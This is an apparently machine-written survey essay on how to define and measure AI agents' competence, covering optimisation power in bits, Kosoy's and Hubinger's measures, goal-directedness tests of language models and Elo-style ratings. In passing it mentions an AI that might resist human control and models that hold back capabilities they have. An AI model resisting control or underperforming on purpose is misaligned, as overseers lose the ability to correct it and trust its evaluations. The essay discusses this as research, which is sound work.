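# How to define and measure the competence of AI agents across environments

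## What a measure of competence has to specify

An agent's competence is how well it achieves given goals in given environments. The agent can be a person, a rat, a chess program or a language model with a web browser. Comparing two agents is fairly easy when both face the same task and the task yields one score. It is harder when both can act in many environments and each does better in some of them, because someone has to decide how to combine the results into an overall ranking. Several measures do this, and they can produce different rankings from the same data.

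In 2012 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looked for an agreed measure of competence in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *How to measure optimisation power*. "Optimisation power" is the forum's term for a system's ability to hit a narrow target in the space of possible outcomes. Under the formula on the forum's wiki, a solution so good that only one random try in a million would match it scores log2(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits. Armstrong wasn't sure what "a million random tries" meant, and he objected that the formula measured how hard a solution was to find, not how good it was. To him, an AI did not seem worth fearing if its solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but barely better.

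Some commenters kept bits as the measure. One of them argued that if a vastly rarer solution is hardly any better, the world leaves little room for improvement in that direction, and a good measure should reflect that. Another commenter pointed to a paper that averages an agent's results over environments specified by random programs, but conceded that nobody can compute this average and that it needs a prior (a set of weights) over environments. A third proposed putting several optimisers in a room and seeing which one remained. As commenters noted, that only makes sense if a much higher-ranked agent nearly always beats a much lower-ranked one, and it may not help with environments that contain a single agent. Someone also recalled a suggestion to test for narrow goals across a canonical set of environments, which is roughly what AI benchmarks do, but said it was far from a formalisation.

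Nobody produced an agreed measure, partly because "optimization power" had more than one meaning. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used it for the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, not for a count of bits. In 2014 a LessWrong user reported in *What is optimization power, formally?* that they had found no real definition in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) was still comparing candidates and hoping for something as settled as Claude Shannon's measure of information.

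### Agents, environments and goals

Most of the formal proposals share a framework, which *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) sets out. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever responds to those actions. It returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's current situation is. As the two take turns, they produce a history of observations, rewards and actions. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on that history. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent's second action is a₂, given everything that has happened so far. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent arrives at that probability, so π could be a program or a human pushing buttons.

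Their example is a guessing game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads before the coins settle. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing apparatus is the environment, and the reward is $1 (both coins) for a right guess and $0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds on average. A cleverer policy keeps a tally and switches its guess when the coins look biased. It does better in environments with heavily biased coins, but may do slightly worse with fair ones if an early run of heads makes it switch.

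Legg and Hutter use reward because a tester cannot in general explain the goal to the agent, just as a trainer cannot explain a trick to a dog. As a result, a low score does not show whether the agent could not solve the task or never worked out what the task was.

Other measures don't use rewards and start from a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best without specifying how much better one is than the next. A utility function adds that information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the difference with three holidays. Someone ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. Suppose they would be equally happy with Bangkok or with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 represent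 this, and so do 1, 4 and 5, because the scale and zero point can change as long as the relative distances stay the same.

### Five choices

A measure of competence has to specify whose goals and which environments count, what baseline to compare the agent with, how to combine the results, and what kind of scale the final number is on. If any of these is left unspecified, two people can apply "the same" measure and get different rankings.

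In the reward framework, the tester builds the goal into the environment. The count of bits, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), starts from the agent's own preference ordering instead. This is the natural choice for anyone worried about a hostile AI, which might be very good at getting what it wants and useless at getting what humans want. But it requires the tester to find out what the agent wants. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, for example, the tester needs a reason to doubt that some mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer is that the hypothesis of a mind with preferences must make later events predictable enough to justify its added complexity. A commenter in Armstrong's thread proposed trying every possible goal and keeping the one on which the system scores highest, but then recognized that this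 would make everything in the universe perfectly competent at the goal of obeying the laws of physics.

The choice of environments alone can reverse a ranking. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable and Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Earlier proposals tended to leave the choice to others. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes two of them. Masum and colleagues would rate AI systems through pairwise comparisons on a broad range of tasks, but they admit that choosing and weighting the tasks is an open challenge. Smith would have researchers contribute tests to a common pool. Legg and Hutter's own proposal includes every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Ben Goertzel, whose abstract somebody posted in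 the 2012 thread, defines intelligence relative to a prior distribution over goals and environments, which makes the choice explicit but doesn't make it easier.

Armstrong was asking about the baseline when he puzzled over the million random tries. A random try could mean pressing a random button at every step or drawing a complete policy at random from some list, and the two need not find the way out of a maze equally often. In a head-to-head contest, the baseline is the opponent. People also use themselves as the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, thinks this is one reason so many people said that AI had made no progress, since they give no credit for a solution that looks obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. The original IQ explicitly compared a child with other children, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old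 scored 120. Legg and Hutter reject this kind of measure for machines because the population of machines keeps changing, so a machine's score would change while the machine stayed the same.

A measure of competence has to specify how to combine results over time as well as across environments. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, their totals are about 90 and 36. The second agent catches up around cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it leads by roughly 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much the evaluator values early reward. Equal weights are an obvious way to combine results from three environments, but they are impossible with infinitely many, so some of those must count for more than others.

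However a measure settles all this, it ends in a number, and numbers invite arithmetic that may not mean anything. The standard guide is Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He sorted scales by how far one can transform the numbers without losing what they represent:

- An ordinal scale records order only, as with the hardness of minerals. Any transformation that preserves order is harmless. Medians make sense and, strictly, means do not.
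- On an interval scale equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention. Celsius is the usual example, and a utility function is another. Means make sense. Ratios do not: an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30.
- A ratio scale has a true zero as well, like length or temperature in kelvins, and only the unit is free.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* adds Stevens's later refinement, "absolute" scales, which cover counts and probabilities and allow no transformation. A win rate is on such a scale, but an agent that wins twice as often isn't necessarily twice as competent. Ratings, the numbers that chess federations fit to contest results, are more like an interval scale, since only the differences between them predict anything.

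Averaging ordinal scores can give badly misleading results. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one coin-flip gamble leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and a second to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only order, replacing the 5 with a 10 changes nothing they represent, and the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better. Stevens granted that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal scores, but warned that the error grows as the real intervals between scores become more unequal.

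Having an interval scale for each environment does not justify adding scores across environments. Two people can have identical utility functions over holidays even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option, so we cannot simply add their utilities. Scores from a maze and an auction have the same problem. The usual remedy is a normalised score, which makes the units equal by stipulation, rescaling each raw score between two reference points such as the worst and best possible results.

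### What an agent did and what it can do

A score records what an agent did on a particular occasion, but people usually want to know what it can do. Legg and Hutter give an example of how much the two can differ. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for each "Yes". After a dozen rounds any sensible player has settled on "Yes", but in the thirteenth round, without warning, the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern may answer "No" and live. Hardly anyone would call him the more competent player, even though he got the better result. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward good choices on average, over enough environments that this kind of luck has little effect on the score.

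A failed test can also mislead, because the test-taker may still have the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, in the narrower sense of an underlying capacity, and performance. A child may understand that other people can hold false beliefs but fail a test of this because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model may be unable to answer such a test in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. Comparisons with humans are also often unfair, because the humans get instructions and practice trials and the models get neither.

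Capability has no settled definition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the philosophers Harding and Sharadin's definition, that a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is hard to know whether a system tried, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to tell a model that lacks a capability from one that has it and did not use it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability without reference to trying, as the targets a system can reach within set budgets of work and limits on input. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of results across groups of similar test items, so a single failed item proves little. Under this last definition, a model that consistently held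 back would seem to lack the capability, but it could well have it under Harding and Sharadin's.

The design of the test matters as much as the definition of competence. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that two systems that both score 99% may differ a good deal in capability if the test cannot separate strong performers. A tester using mazes, for instance, could instead report the size of the largest maze that a system reliably solves.

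### Three agents, three winners

An invented example shows how the measures disagree. Three agents, X, Y and Z, each face a maze, an auction and a foraging task. They are tested often enough, and under fair enough conditions, that luck and misunderstood instructions don't affect the results. Each cell of the table gives a normalised score from 0 to 1 and, in brackets, the number of bits, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of random policies that do at least as well. Ten bits means that about one random policy in a thousand does at least as well.

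| Environment | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.90 (10) | 0.80 (4) | 0.50 (2) |
| Auction | 0.10 (1) | 0.70 (3) | 0.60 (2) |
| Foraging | 0.20 (1) | 0.60 (3) | 0.50 (2) |

The agents also play a separate two-player game, in which each pair meets equally often. X beats Z 60% of the time, Z beats Y 80% of the time, and Y beats X 60% of the time.

X is the most competent of the three agents by total bits, Y by the plain average of the scores, and Z by overall win rate in the game, although Z does not come first in any of the three environments.

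## Optimisation power, or how rarely chance would do as well

X has the highest total in the example mainly because chance would so rarely match its result in the maze. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the idea behind this way of scoring with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them give a working car. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. The Corolla isn't optimal, since a tiny share of possible designs are faster or safer, but its designers still had to hit a very small target, and optimisation power measures how small that target is.

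The definition requires the agent's preference ordering over outcomes and a measure that gives the size of any set of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, the measure can be a simple count. Let p be the size of the set of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, divided by the size of the whole outcome space. The agent's optimisation power is then −log2 p, in bits, so each extra bit means that p is half as large. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when p is tiny. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that anyone reordering the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

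Armstrong applied the formula to a world with eight equally likely states, ranked from 0 (worst) to 7 (best). An agent that brings about state 7 scores 3 bits, because only one of the eight states is that good. State 6 scores 2 bits, because two states are at least as good, and state 4 scores 1 bit, because four are. State 0 scores 0 bits, because every state is at least as good.

### What the bits record

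This calculation uses only the ranking of the states, so a tester can score an agent without a reward scale. State 7 could have a utility of 7 or ten trillion, and an agent that reaches it would still get 3 bits. The input is ordinal, in Stevens's terms, but the score is the logarithm of a probability, so arithmetic on it can be meaningful.

That probability is how likely an outcome at least this good would be if no optimiser were at work. Yudkowsky treats a high number of bits as strong evidence that there was one. One commenter on his post thought that this repeated the fallacy behind p-values, which also give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is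 right that we have to compare how probable this exact outcome is with an optimiser and without one. But the objection matters little when we already accept that both systems are agents and only want to compare them.

Even a goal that predicts behaviour well can be superfluous. A coin that always lands heads scores one bit per toss towards the "goal" of landing heads, but we can simply say that it always lands heads, without mentioning a goal. A goal is more useful for describing Deep Blue, because a spectator can predict that it will win much more easily than they can predict its moves.

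Bits add up over independent tasks. If an agent's result is in the top quarter of outcomes in one task (2 bits) and the top eighth in another (3 bits), then 1/32 of the joint outcomes are at least as good in both tasks, which gives 5 bits. If only the sum of the results matters, the total is lower, because a better result in one task can make up for a worse one in the other. For example, an agent that reaches state 6 in each of two copies of the eight-state world gets 4 bits by addition. But six of the 64 joint outcomes have a sum of at least 12, which gives log2(64/6), or about 3.4 bits.

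In the example, X's 10, 1 and 1 bits add up to 12, Y's 4, 3 and 3 to 10, and Z's three 2s to 6. If someone drew a random policy separately for each environment, the probability of doing at least as well as X in all three would be 1 in 4,096, compared with 1 in 1,024 for Y and 1 in 64 for Z. X's total is less impressive than it looks because X has only one bit in both the auction and the foraging task. One bit means that half of all random policies do at least as well, so X is only as good as the median random policy in those two environments. X leads because of the maze, where it scores 0.90 to Y's 0.80, but a random policy is 64 times as likely to score at least 0.80 as at least 0.90.

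A total also grows with the number of tasks. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always solves a small puzzle with eight states. It gets 3 bits for solving the puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice, although it is the same machine. To measure a property of the machine itself rather than how much it has done, the commenter proposed taking the expected number of bits per attempt, given how often the machine reaches each state. In the example with three environments, averaging gives 4, 3.3 and 2 bits per environment, so the order stays the same. These averages should be compared with a random policy's average, which is above zero because luck earns some bits too. If ties are rare, a randomly drawn policy gets 1.44 bits on average, not far below Z's 2 bits.

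### From outcomes to policies

An outcome depends on more than the agent's choices. Armstrong's measure gives an idiot king more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He accepted this because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual position, but it is a problem for a measure of competence. One of Yudkowsky's commenters imagined a village idiot who happens to know the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, and can therefore do things Einstein can't. Another imagined a vastly intelligent AI on a disk, with electrical power and all kinds of sensors but no way to affect the outside world. It would score zero bits because it can't influence any outcome.

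The natural remedy is to put the agents in the same situation and count policies instead of outcomes, as in the example's table. But a policy usually has several possible outcomes, and an ordering of outcomes doesn't determine how to rank probability distributions over them. Yudkowsky accepts in *Optimization* that ranking these takes a utility function, and suggests counting the plans whose expected utility is at least as high as that of the agent's plan. The tester also needs good probabilities. If the agent knows better than the tester what its plan will lead to, the tester will underestimate the agent.

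Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, extended the count to a whole model by matching it to a quantilizer. This is a system that picks at random from the best fraction q of its options, given some base distribution over them, instead of picking the best one. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth, which is roughly as good as drawing ten options and keeping the best. To score a model, find the largest q at which the quantilizer still does at least as well as the model on average, and take −log2 q. (Hubinger wrote "smallest", but that must be a slip. The quantilizer only gets better as q shrinks, so every smaller fraction would qualify too.)

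If the utilities in the eight-state world run from 0 to 7, a model that always reaches state 7 matches a quantilizer with q = 1/8 and gets 3 bits, as before. A model that always reaches state 6 now gets 1.4 bits instead of 2, because a quantilizer that draws from the top three states also averages 6. The measure also handles uncertain outcomes. A model with even chances of states 7 and 4 averages 5.5, matches q = 1/2 and gets 1 bit. The drawback is that the score now depends on the size of the utilities as well as their order. If state 7 is worth ten trillion, chance averages over a trillion, and a model that always reaches state 6 gets no bits.

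For the base distribution, Hubinger favours a universal prior, which treats policies as programs and gives simpler ones more weight, so a goal that needs a more complex policy takes more bits. He wanted to compare how well one system serves different goals. He worried about an AI that obeys a company's chief executive but is much better at making money than at promoting the other things the executive values. Raw results won't reveal this imbalance, because some goals are harder than others. Measuring in bits might, because it shows how high the AI's policy ranks among possible policies for each goal.

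Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, starts from a different problem. For any policy whatsoever, we can invent a reward function that rewards exactly what the policy does, and by that standard the policy is perfect. Under her definition, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find a goal U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

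C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

Here C is complexity in bits, and D(ζ) measures how contrived the beliefs are by their divergence from a general prior that favours simple environments. So g is how many more bits it takes to describe the simplest equally good policy than to describe its goal and beliefs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simplest policy that plays chess as well as some program has a complexity of 1,000 bits, and that the rules of chess and the aim of winning take 150 bits to state. Then g is 850. If we say instead that the program's goal is to make exactly the moves it makes, stating the goal takes about 1,000 bits, and g is close to zero. Goals that everything satisfies, such as obeying the laws of physics, don't raise g on Kosoy's definition either, because the simplest policy of all satisfies them too.

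One version of Kosoy's measure includes computing time and memory in a program's complexity, as well as its length. If only length counted, g would be near zero unless the beliefs were uncomputable, because "Work out the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is a short program. The measure takes the logarithm of time, so that a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much complexity as writing n bits into the program.

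The three proposals are closely related. Suppose we fix the goal and the beliefs, give each policy a weight of 2^(−C), where C is its complexity, and count policies the way Yudkowsky counts outcomes. The simplest policies that do well enough have most of the weight, so the result in bits is roughly the complexity of the simplest one. Subtracting the bits for the goal and the beliefs gives essentially Kosoy's g. Hubinger's measure with a universal prior is close to the same count without the subtraction. Kosoy advised Hubinger to subtract the complexity of the goal when comparing goals, and he agreed. Without that subtraction, a method that works equally well for every goal would get more bits for goals that take longer to state, because a policy has to contain its goal somewhere.

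### Subtraction and satisfiability

A commenter in the 2012 thread *How to measure optimisation power* objected that measuring in bits leaves out how hard a problem is to solve. Suppose that in one problem the agent is given x and z and has to find the y for which x + y = z. In another, Boolean satisfiability, it is given a logical formula and has to find true-or-false values for the variables that make the formula true. Subtraction solves the first problem at once, while nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of the second. Yet if y is a 20-digit binary number and the formula has 20 variables and a single solution, a random answer has a 1 in 2^20 chance of being right in either problem, so a correct answer is worth 20 bits in both. The scores are also equal with 2,000 digits and 2,000 variables. By this measure, a simple calculator program is as powerful as a machine that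 can solve any formula.

Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in 2008. A commenter compared two ways of writing ten million bits: making all neighbouring bits the same, or making a nice song in MP3 format. Only two strings solve the first problem, all zeros and all ones, so a solution is worth 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings are nice songs, so a song is worth fewer bits, although writing one is surely harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem seems easy because a human immediately thinks of a short program that solves it. It would be harder than the song for someone who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one is right. He called what the commenter had in mind "impressiveness", and thought we should construct it from optimisation power and facts about how humans search. Otherwise, he argued, we would have to say that checkers takes no optimisation power, now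 that a program plays it perfectly.

This is a fair defence of the definition, but it leaves a gap when we use the definition to measure competence. The objection hardly matters when two agents face the same task, because the task is equally hard for both, but it does matter once we add up bits from different tasks. X's 10 bits in the maze could come from a rule as simple as keeping one hand on the wall, while Y's 3 bits in the auction could come from real skill at reading the other bidders. Kosoy's measure can separate such cases, but probably only in the version that counts computing time. A program that tries every combination of values is very short, so program length alone would barely distinguish satisfiability from subtraction. Yudkowsky would also divide the bits by the resources used before calling the result intelligence.

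### Being directed at a goal and being good at reaching it

Yudkowsky offered the definition as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and didn't expect anyone to calculate exact bits for real problems. Researchers have instead measured goal-directedness, a related property that is easy to mistake for competence.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80% of the time. To score the mouse, they imagine a family of mice that want the cheese but pursue it with varying reliability. Each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so a mouse with β = 0 moves at random and one with a very high β almost always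 goes towards the cheese. This is the most random way to behave for any given rate of success, so they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

They then take the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves and measure how much better it predicts them than a coin flip. The average log probability of the moves is −0.50 with the best β and −0.69 with a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets 0.69. The logarithms are natural, so 0.69 is one bit, the same amount Yudkowsky's count gives for getting the better of two equally likely outcomes.

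But β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69, the same score as the best possible cheese-finder. Its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal, with the sign reversed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this could be fixed by making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, but they leave the fix out for simplicity.

In CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares, an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The agent's MEG fell towards zero as the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%. MEG also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to four, even though the agent still acted optimally. Optimisation power behaves the same way, since an easier goal is a larger target and hitting it is weaker evidence of skill. With the larger goal, the score stayed high if it was based on the goal that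 best explained the behaviour instead of one that was fixed in advance. This is because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent with a narrower goal.

The experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which variables the tester looks at. With a rich enough choice of goals, every deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The same behaviour can fit several goals. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might be trying to win or to win by a certain margin. Optimisation power has the same problem, because a stricter goal is a smaller target, so the same behaviour gets more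 bits for hitting it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random wandering is then optimal, and no behaviour can show whether the mouse wanted to end up there. This is a difficulty for a theory of goals but not for a measure of competence, which can reasonably give no credit for an outcome the agent could not avoid.

They also complain that behavioural measures run together being directed at a goal and having the capacity to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

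(actual result − random result) / (best result the agent's capabilities allow − random result).

Suppose the task is to stack the two tallest of several blocks, and picking at random gives a 15 cm tower on average. One model measures well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm, so it scores 0.75, the share of its possible gain over random picking that it achieves. A less capable model could average at most 16 cm and achieves that, so it scores 1. The first model is more competent by results because it builds taller towers, although the second makes fuller use of its abilities.

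Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model's capabilities allow by first testing it on the parts of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block from noisy measurements. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in isolation. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks at a time. No model scored as fully goal-directed on the tallest-tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so.

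In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high for goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a specified tower in isolation but no better than the others at the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it didn't close the gap in the case that Everitt and colleagues tested.

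These results depend on the assumptions that small tasks demand less motivation than large ones and that a model can combine the parts. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. Even so, one could fairly call a model incompetent at a larger task if it fails to measure properly during that task, and any score based on results will treat it as incompetent.

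Looking inside a model may help to separate the two explanations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids it could see in full. It chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser, although its instructions stayed the same. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. But it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This distraction would have been hard to detect from the success rate alone.

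They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. They used these to recover a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. An agent that takes a wrong turn because its map is wrong may be fully directed at the goal and still be bad at reaching it.

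## Head-to-head contests between agents

Counting bits requires a ranking of outcomes and an estimate of how often chance would do as well, but a contest between two agents requires neither. A tester records who wins each game, and after enough games one agent is ahead. In the example, Z ranks first by this method because it wins 60% of its games.

A contest also gets harder as the agents get better, because their opponents improve too. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make this argument for *TextArena*, their collection of text games for language models. By 2025 leading models had nearly perfect scores on older benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Researchers responded by writing harder tests, but people may eventually be unable to write questions that are hard enough. A contest has no fixed top score, and the better of two agents should still win more often.

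Head-to-head contests can only reveal a difference in ability if that difference can affect the result. TextArena includes noughts and crosses, in which two flawless players always draw, so any further ability makes no difference. Chess and negotiation leave much more room for greater ability to affect the result.

Some people also care about the outcome of a contest itself. Anyone who worries that an AI might resist human control wants to know who would win, which is presumably why a commenter in Armstrong's thread wanted to put several optimisers in a room. Someone choosing a trading program has a similar interest, because a program that makes money on recorded prices may lose money once other traders learn to anticipate its orders. Tests on recorded prices would not reveal this.

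A win only shows that one agent is better than another. A 60% win rate could come from a match-up between two beginners or two grandmasters. To tell these cases apart, we need results that connect both pairs to a common set of opponents.

### Turning wins into ratings

The standard way to connect such results is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each agent i a positive strength s_i and assumes that the odds of i beating j are s_i to s_j. Suppose A wins three games against B for every one it loses, and B wins two against C for every one it loses. The model predicts that A will win six games against C for every one it loses, even if they have never played each other. Real odds may not multiply like this, but every comparison between agents that haven't played each other depends on the assumption that they do.

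Elo, the rating system best known from chess, puts the same model on a logarithmic scale, so that strengths multiply while ratings add. If agent i's rating is θ_i = 400 × log10 s_i, the probability that i beats j is

s_i / (s_i + s_j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((θ_j − θ_i)/400)).

The expected win rate is a logistic function of the difference in ratings, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the ratings are equal. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one. Adding the same number to every agent's rating does not change these predictions.

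There are two common ways to fit the ratings. The online method updates them after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K controls the size of the rating change. With K = 32, an agent gains 16 points for beating an equal, 24 for beating an opponent rated 200 points higher, and 8 for beating one rated 200 points lower. The opponent loses as many points as the agent gains. This method suits human players, whose ability changes over the years, because recent games count for more. But the final ratings then depend on the order of the games, which is a drawback if the players are programs that never change.

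The batch method uses all the games at once to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If we differentiate the log probability of the results with respect to one agent's rating and set the derivative to zero, we find that the agent's expected number of wins under the model, over the games it played, must equal the number it won.

That is enough to fit the example. X wins 50% of its games and Y wins 40%, so by symmetry we can put X at 0, Z at d and Y at −d. Z wins 40% against X and 80% against Y, which makes 1.2 wins for every two games, so d has to satisfy

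1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) + 1/(1 + 10^(−2d/400)) = 1.2.

With d = 47 the two terms are 0.567 and 0.632, which add up to about 1.2. The ratings are therefore about +47 for Z, 0 for X and −47 for Y. These ratings make Z the favourite against X, even though X wins 60% of their games. This happens because the three agents form a cycle, which no single scale can reproduce.

In the example, the ratings put the agents in the same order as their win rates, as they always do when every pair meets equally often. The model is more useful when the schedule is uneven, because an agent that wins half its games against strong opponents gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak opponents.

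TrueSkill, which Guertler and colleagues use, also tracks how uncertain each rating is. It describes an agent's skill by a normal distribution, which in TextArena starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. A surprising result moves a newcomer's rating much more than an established agent's. The starting distribution also keeps the rating finite for an agent that has won every game. The batch method can't do this, because a higher rating always makes those results more probable. TrueSkill can handle teams and games with more than two players, and Guertler and colleagues report that it consistently reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo did.

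*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Elo recovers a correct ranking compared with several alternatives. In each round, a method selected a task and two agents (at random, in Elo's case), then used both agents' scores to update its ranking. Elo counted the higher score as a win, a rule that can turn any set of solo tasks into a contest. The error measure combined how many of the best agents a method failed to identify with how many pairs of agents it put in the wrong order.

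Elo was consistently reliable in practice, despite its known theoretical failings. A newer method that draws on voting theory did about as well as Elo on synthetic data and significantly better on real results from agents that play Atari video games. The synthetic data probably favored Elo, because Lanctot and colleagues generated each task's ranking as a noisy copy of one true ranking.

### The choice of opponents

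All these methods take the set of opponents as given. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, make it an explicit part of the definition. They call the other participants a line-up and each position in an environment a slot. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) Σ_i w(i, μ) Σ_l w(l) R_i(μ, l, π),

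where R_i is the average reward that π can expect in slot i of environment μ with line-up l, and each w is a weight that the tester chooses. In other words, the score is an average over environments, positions and companions. Agents on the same team receive the same reward, so the formula covers cooperation as well as competition.

The weights given to different line-ups can easily decide which agent ranks first. Suppose X, Y and Z each play against a pool that is 80% copies of Z, 10% X and 10% Y, and that every agent wins half its games against its own copies. X wins 57% of its games, Z 52% and Y 27%, so X ranks first. If the pool is instead 80% X and 10% each of the others, Y ranks first with 55%, although the agents themselves haven't changed. A rating from a public leaderboard likewise depends on which agents happened to enter, and extra copies or near copies of an entrant can shift it.

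Filling the pool with strong opponents requires already knowing which agents are strong. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier proposal that avoids this circularity by recursion. It starts with some distribution of agents, gives more weight to those that perform well, and repeats this with the new distribution. They doubt that this leads easily to a practical test.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also list properties that a good test should have. The most important is that the agents really interact. Suppose two agents are in separate copies of the same maze, with the rewards adjusted so that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Neither agent can notice the other, so the test only measures how well they solve mazes, even though it is scored like a contest. They therefore ask how much an agent's reward changes, and how much its actions change, when a tester swaps the other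 participants. In the maze example, a swap changes the agent's reward but not its actions.

A related property, anticipation, is whether an agent benefits from predicting what its opponent will do. In a competitive game, it is measured by comparing the agent's reward against a purposeful opponent with its reward against one that acts at random. If a predator catches prey with regular habits more often than prey that wanders randomly, it benefits from anticipation. A test without this benefit may provide little information about social ability, even if the agents affect one another.

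Other properties are more practical:

- A test should discriminate, which means that different agents should get different results.
- Its results should allow grading. To measure this, take every set of three agents and check whether their results against each other put them in a strict order. X, Y and Z fail.
- Ideally it is symmetric, so that an agent's position doesn't matter. Chess isn't, because White moves first, so a fair match has to let both players have both colours.

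### Playing against every program

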